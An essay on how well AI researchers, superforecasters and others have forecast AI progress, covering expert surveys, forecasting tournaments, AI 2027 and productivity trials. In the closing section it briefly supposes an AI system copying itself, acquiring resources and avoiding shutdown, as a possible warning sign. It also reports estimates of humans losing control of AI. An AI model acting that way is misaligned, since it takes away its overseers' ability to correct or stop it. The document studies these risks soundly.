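Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet when they separated experts from non-experts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, noticed that the pair's public dataset had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, and one of these was labelled "expert authority". It seems to have covered experts who gave opinions without reasons, as well as laypeople who relied on experts. It applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed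 to experts. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions properly by group. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and only 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups' predictions differed, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

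These figures can't show who was more accurate, since most of the predicted dates were still in the future. The original finding couldn't either, because it was only about whether the predictions were similar. It was still repeated as a finding about accuracy. For example, Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, which covers a survey published in 2024, said that 2012 research had found experts no more accurate than the public.

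### Asking thousands of researchers

Grace's project also runs that survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and defines an expert as someone who has recently published at a leading AI venue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which went to people who had presented papers at two machine learning conferences. Since 2023 the organisers have written to authors from five conferences and a journal. Most of these people are AI practitioners, but their papers may have nothing to do with human-level AI.

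The main question is when unaided machines will be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents are asked a similar question about all occupations. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts give each outcome a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
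| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest round of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and dropped the people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. It therefore misses many of the people who see unreleased models.

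Critics also worry about response rates of 10% or 15%. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the organisers paid people to take part. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern, yet their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as everyone else's. She found only one sizeable bias in the predicted dates. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fuller response would probably have produced earlier dates.

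The 2016 survey gives a stronger reason to doubt that practice teaches people when AI will arrive. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's answer, but where they had studied as undergraduates did. Those who had gone to Asian universities expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had gone to North American ones expected it in 74. By 2023, forecasts from graduates of Asian universities were only 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

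### Why jobs seemed harder than tasks

In 2016 the researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task within 45 years, but they put the same chance for every occupation at 122 years. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily believed both figures. But people were randomly assigned to the questions, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the gap was still 56 years in the latest round.

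Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them think of obstacles, as studying radiologists' work did for Joshua Gans. Only people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although in the 2023 survey they were told to consider only whether machines could do the work.

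In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2017) offers a more cynical explanation. Researchers may want funders to believe that researchers can solve AI within their careers, and voters to believe that AI won't take the job of anyone now working. They would then give an early date for tasks and a late one for jobs. However, the survey was confidential, so respondents had little to gain by saying what funders and voters wanted to hear.

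Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests instead that most respondents had no settled opinion, and that many had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms and made up an answer when asked. Another experiment in the same surveys supports him. The organisers asked half the respondents in what year the probability that AI could do every task would reach a given level, and the other half how probable this was by a given year. In 2023, one version put a 50% chance 17 years away and the other put it 34 years away. Both versions asked about tasks, so confusion about jobs or employers can't explain the difference.

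AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast. This would be more honest than quoting only the earlier date, as news reports tend to do. But the combined forecast won't reflect much thought if neither answer does.

The researchers' estimates of danger have the same weakness. In the 2023 survey, one group's median estimate was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group's median estimate was a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

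By December 2024 the median on the broader question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Grace considers the forecasts rough but points out that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction. The survey is good evidence against that claim, even if the exact percentages mean little.

### The milestones

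Forecasts of extinction or of machines that can do everything are hard to check, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded these in 2023. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019 and write a good high school history essay in 2023. Overall, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They were 90% sure of only one thing that failed to happen, which was AI beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

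Alexander said he would have been in awe of the researchers if Grace hadn't asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They predicted the poker milestone for 2027, although a program had already reached it in 2019. Questions about past achievements might have confused them as trick questions, but ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also had almost no relation to the actual order.

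Alexander suspects the first group did so well because people often answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something hard but not impossible. They would give the same answer in 2016 and in 2022. If the thing then happened in 2023, the 2016 group would look much more accurate, even though neither group knew more. If the researchers had been predicting particular years, the dates should have stayed roughly the same between surveys. If they had been giving stock intervals, the dates should have moved six years later. The median date moved three years later, halfway between those predictions.

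Alexander's favourable verdict on the 2016 forecasts is also out of date, because he could grade only milestones that had already happened or whose forecast dates had passed. The researchers who made those forecasts didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066.

### Thirty years out on mathematics

The December 2024 survey asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median answer of about 2054, roughly 30 years after the survey. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

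By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. One result ahead of the median forecast could be a fluke, but luck is a poor explanation for so many. Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected mathematics to take AI longer than wiring a new house, with 17 years for the wiring, 22 for publishable theorems and 27 for a Millennium-type problem.

Some experts came closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a different survey in 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The experts disagreed even on a question about computers that didn't involve employers or laws.

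The critics did no better. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Like Dreyfus, Marcus expected AI to disappoint, but this time the prediction proved wrong within about 15 months.

### Optimists in the field

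Before these results, the usual complaint was that AI researchers expected too much too soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes this to selection. People who already believe AI will advance quickly are more likely to choose a career in it, and the most hopeful are more likely to work on human-level AI. Their forecasts would therefore be earlier than those of equally well-informed people who had chosen other work. In the dataset that Armstrong and Sotala used, the median prediction from researchers on general AI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers, who predicted earlier dates than outsiders. AI Impacts took gaps of this size as a rough upper limit on the bias, and concluded that published forecasts were probably too early by decades.

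It acknowledged that the gaps could also come from knowledge, since the people closest to the problem may expect success soonest because they have noticed something that others haven't. The data don't show which explanation is right, but following the advice and moving the researchers' dates back by decades would have made the recent forecasts less accurate.

Optimists may still be more likely to go into AI. The selection argument compares researchers with equally informed outsiders, so it could be right even if nearly everyone, including the researchers, expects too little progress. Todd found that the general public underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts did. Selection may also have weakened as the field grew. Someone who took a job in machine learning in 1990 probably had unusual faith in it, whereas by 2020 it was a well-paid career for people with no particular opinion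 about human-level AI. And if the most optimistic researchers have moved to companies that seldom publish, ESPAI has been losing them from its sample.

Todd, who is not an AI practitioner, also predicted slower progress than occurred, and he gives two reasons. AI began to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so another year of the same progress may take a score from 10% to 20% rather than to 12%. Neither mistake has much to do with knowing how to train a model. He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so the underestimates concern AI's abilities more than its effects.

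### Predicting experiments

Human-level AI may be too big a subject for a test of researchers' judgment. A more favourable test would be to ask them which of two ideas in their own area will work better, since they make such choices all the time.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well 25 researchers who study language models could predict research results. They took pairs of competing methods from recent papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and removed the results. Five researchers judged each pair, and most had published on its topic. The researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers each.

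The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss would be. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the score rose to 60%. But they picked these researchers after seeing the results, and with about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five people tossing coins would usually do at least as well. Individual researchers sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

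The test was small, and Wen and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs. The researchers who took it spent about nine minutes on each pair and couldn't run a quick trial, as they would at work. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience gives researchers a reliable sense of what will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later project on the same task, assumes that researchers "routinely form useful intuitions" about such outcomes, but the researchers in this test showed no sign of them.

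An AI system did better. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before this training, it did no better than chance. It had never run an experiment, so it must have learned which ideas succeed from written results. This counts against Polanyi's argument, at least for this task, because it suggests that some of the knowledge researchers supposedly gain only through practice can be learned by reading enough published research.

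Researchers who can't pick the better of two methods might still predict the whole field's progress. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress over longer periods has been remarkably regular in areas such as computer hardware and solar energy. They hoped AI experts could use similar trends in AI. The researchers who answered in December 2024 had eight more years of such trends, and half of them still expected a Millennium-type problem to remain unsolved until at least the 2050s.

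## Which groups have forecast recent AI progress best

The researchers who expected a Millennium-type problem to last until the 2050s were badly wrong, but that doesn't show anyone else would have done better. A fair comparison needs groups that answered the same questions at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two such comparisons, a tournament in 2022 and a monthly survey that began in 2025.

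### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, had 169 participants, about 80 experts and 90 superforecasters. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, described the method in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts studied subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease, or worked on them in industry. The superforecasters had earned that status in Tetlock's earlier work. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, then in a mixed team, and finally after seeing what other teams thought. The discussions lasted four months, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

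By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

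The two groups differed much more on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on four tests of AI systems.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
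| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were much further off.

Experts may have done better than superforecasters on AI because they knew more about it, or because experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study and AI was the field where it came. Subject knowledge alone wouldn't explain why experts did worse on green technology, but the second explanation would. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. A handful of questions can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

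### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the experts expected an AI to win gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. It happened in July 2025. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, gives

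Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

The experts did slightly better, since a lower Brier score is better. The score can't go above 1, so if an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a very low probability scores only a little better than one who gave it an even lower probability.

The logarithmic score has no such ceiling. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better:

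Experts: −ln(0.086) ≈ 2.45

Superforecasters: −ln(0.023) ≈ 3.77

This rule compares forecasts by their ratio. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3.7, which is about 1.3.

The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.02. If two other forecasters give the winner of an election a 70% and a 60% chance, their scores differ by 0.07. The Brier score therefore rewards a slightly better election forecast more than a probability of catastrophe that was a hundred times higher. The logarithmic score reverses this, with gaps of 4.6 for the catastrophe and 0.15 for the election. Its drawback is that a single confident mistake can outweigh years of good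 forecasts, and anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

The same arithmetic may help explain how the groups could tie overall. If no AI had won gold by July 2025, the superforecasters would have had the better Brier score on that question, by about 0.007. About 17 results like that would cancel out their loss on the Olympiad question, and many of the XPT's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

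### Trend lines and crowds

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two very simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result should count against anyone who claims authority based on personal judgment.

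The median forecast of all the participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. A median works by letting some people's overestimates offset other people's underestimates, so it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as they did about AI.

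### The monthly panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists who answered in August and September 2025. Of the 277 experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. At least 157 of them came from groups that don't normally build AI, so when LEAP's "AI experts" forecast well, the credit doesn't go mainly to AI practitioners.

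Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

One of the biggest misses was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was also too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (a year's income at the current rate) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast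 for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

The ranking of the groups may already have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026. One question used a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of a software task is the time it takes human experts. Panellists predicted the length of the longest tasks that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and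 close to the other two.

Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did, in 2028 rather than 2030. Since the previous summer, their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 had risen about twice as much as the experts' had. Frequent revision is one of the habits that made superforecasters successful in Tetlock's tournament, and here it seems to have helped them catch up with the experts. But they made these revisions after a year of very visible progress, and accurate forecasts would have been more useful to decision-makers before then.

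Todd's judgment of company leaders rests on a looser comparison, because they didn't answer the panel's questions. They chose what to predict and how vaguely to put it. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Elon Musk's claim, quoted by Gizmodo, that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 doesn't fit that pattern well. Company leaders also have an interest in making bold predictions, and a year of fast progress makes those predictions look honest.

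### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. It is a detailed story about a company that automates its own programming and reaches superintelligence during 2027. A small group wrote it, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy graduate student and the former OpenAI researcher who testified in New York. His co-authors included the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

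Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. That judgment isn't independent, since the blog is Alexander's own. But OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year after the forecast appeared, and he stayed until 2024. He didn't train models there, but he worked among people who did, which is how Collins and Evans think outsiders acquire interactional expertise.

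Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so developments that should have taken a year would take about a year and a half. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the project didn't want those to dominate the result. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

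The scenario overestimated some kinds of progress and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be earning revenue at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. The project later found a mistake in a graph it had published with the scenario. Progress on the length of programming tasks AI could complete was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as a central path from the model the graph was supposed to illustrate.

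The forecasters behind the scenario disagreed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote its timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long as the others did. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch noted that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from 2028 to 2029 and that Lifland's was about 2032, and it treated both as light evidence for its own slower view. The scenario described the single course of events that the forecasters found most likely, not their median forecast. Its central claim about superintelligence also concerns 2027. So far, they have described the lead-up to superintelligence well, but the event itself may not happen.

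### The AI Digest survey

Another group forecast AI's test scores well, guessing neither much too high nor much too low. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI's progress over the next year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped to analyse the results, says 421 people took part. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

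| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
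| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is especially good compared with LEAP's. The mostly junior enthusiasts who made it expected AI to score 40% by the end of 2025. Most LEAP panellists, asked at least half a year later, didn't expect it to reach 32% by the end of 2026.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. If anything, the later group did slightly better. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that people who expect human-level AI soon understand something others don't. After reading some respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thought they underestimated Cybench partly because they hadn't extended the existing trend. In the XPT, too, extending the trend gave more accurate forecasts than the participants did.

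The respondents were less accurate about dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates its models' abilities in areas such as hacking under its own safety framework, and the respondents forecast whether four of these ratings would rise. OpenAI removed one of the four, for persuasion, from the framework in April 2025, so only three questions can be scored. The median probabilities of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill, but their deep concern about AI catastrophe evidently didn't make them good at predicting how soon a company would report dangerous abilities.

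### A trial that surprised everyone

All these groups underestimated at least some of AI's progress, but experts can also expect too much. In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, then measured how much the tools changed the time the work took (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

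They also described the trial to experts in advance and asked them to predict the result. Economists expected the tasks to take 39% less time with AI, and machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, expected 38% less. The programmers themselves expected 24% less. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterward, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

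Technical knowledge of AI barely helped with this question, since the machine learning experts were no closer than the economists. The programmers were still wrong after doing the work. However, the trial was small, and the estimated slowdown had a margin of uncertainty from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their enormous projects well, which left less for an AI to contribute.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for people returning from the first trial and 4% less for newcomers, although both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic users tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also didn't submit some tasks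 because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the improvement, but believes that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026.

The experts may therefore have been early rather than permanently wrong, as Hinton hopes he was about radiologists. Their mistake still matters, because a policymaker who asked them in early 2025 how useful AI was for skilled programmers would have got a confident and false answer. METR (2026) has since also surveyed people about how much AI helps them, a method it considers flawed but useful. The survey answers need considerable caution, because the first group of programmers judged their own speed so badly.

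### Four questions or one

The four AI results in the XPT are probably not independent of one another. If they were, one could multiply their probabilities together, and superforecasters would have given all four results a chance of about 1 in 32,000, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of 65, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better.

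But the four tests weren't independent. Better language models raised the scores on all of them, so a forecaster who failed to foresee that one general improvement would get all four wrong. If the tests were a single question asked four times, the results would favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. The right factor is somewhere between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one. Most of the 2025 and 2026 results have the same problem, because mathematics scores, programming scores and companies' revenue rose together as the models got better.

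People who always expect fast progress also look accurate whenever progress happens to be fast. Optimists have looked right since about 2021, just as Dreyfus did during the decades when AI disappointed people. Forecasters who expected rapid progress in every area would have done worse on other questions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly than the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, while language and programming advanced faster.

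Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the XPT, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on MATH and MMLU for June 2022. They expected 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Superforecasters then underestimated progress on the same two tests in the XPT.

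Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. A year later he published new forecasts for both tests, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges. He had written down his predictions and checked them, which few AI researchers do, and he seems to have learned from the result, though one professor's improvement proves little about the profession.

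The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and depends less on test scores. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of this at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

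## Whether accurate short-run forecasters should be trusted on catastrophic risk

Experts in the XPT predicted AI test scores better than superforecasters did, and they were also much more worried about extinction. Their better predictions do not show that they are probably right about extinction, because test scores measure how fast AI is improving, while the risk of extinction also depends on whether people lose control of AI and what happens if they do.

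### The estimates for 2100

The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction was defined as world population falling below 5,000. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered this question. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

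The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This commenter also suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which may have made them more willing to accept arguments for catastrophe.

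Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That fits the suspicion, but one would expect the same pattern if those participants were right, since someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive in 2040 has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2024.

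The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, so perhaps they should now be more worried. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even if the superforecasters fully accepted that AGI would exist by 2070, their median would therefore be only a sixth of the experts'. An arrival long before 2070 might justify a bigger increase, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after AGI exists, and AI test scores provide little evidence about that.

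### What a correlation of zero means

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n people shows a correlation of zero, the true correlation could be within about 2/√n of zero. For all 169 participants, the range is −0.15 to 0.15, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. For the 29 AI experts alone, it is −0.37 to 0.37, so a moderate link is possible.

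Accuracy on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, and luck in the scores makes any correlation between skill and worry about AI look smaller than it is. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which this sample could barely detect. Many of the questions weren't about AI, and the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about the near future, so short-run results could hardly distinguish between them.

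The main limitation, which a bigger sample wouldn't remove, is that the institute could only compare forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions with their opinions about long-run risk. Nobody knows yet whether people who were accurate about 2024 will be accurate about 2100. If the skill does carry over, one might expect the more accurate forecasters' estimates to lean towards the truth, so the lack of any lean is slight evidence that it doesn't. But there would also be no lean if the truth were near the middle of everybody's estimates. For now, the result means that neither side can claim the best forecasters agree with it.

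The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward participants, so they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting one another's forecasts. The participants who did this best were less worried about AI. The median probability of extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and may just know how their friends think.

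### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that the debate had also failed because many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had a dozen other questions to discuss. The institute had already run a second debate, about AI alone, in April and May 2023.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse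 lasting at least a million years.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had received more attention since GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. People are similarly stubborn on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents clearly said that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

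The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both saw roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

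These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out when humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The definition of catastrophe may also have exaggerated the gap. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he found the focus on extinction potentially misleading because he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

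Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

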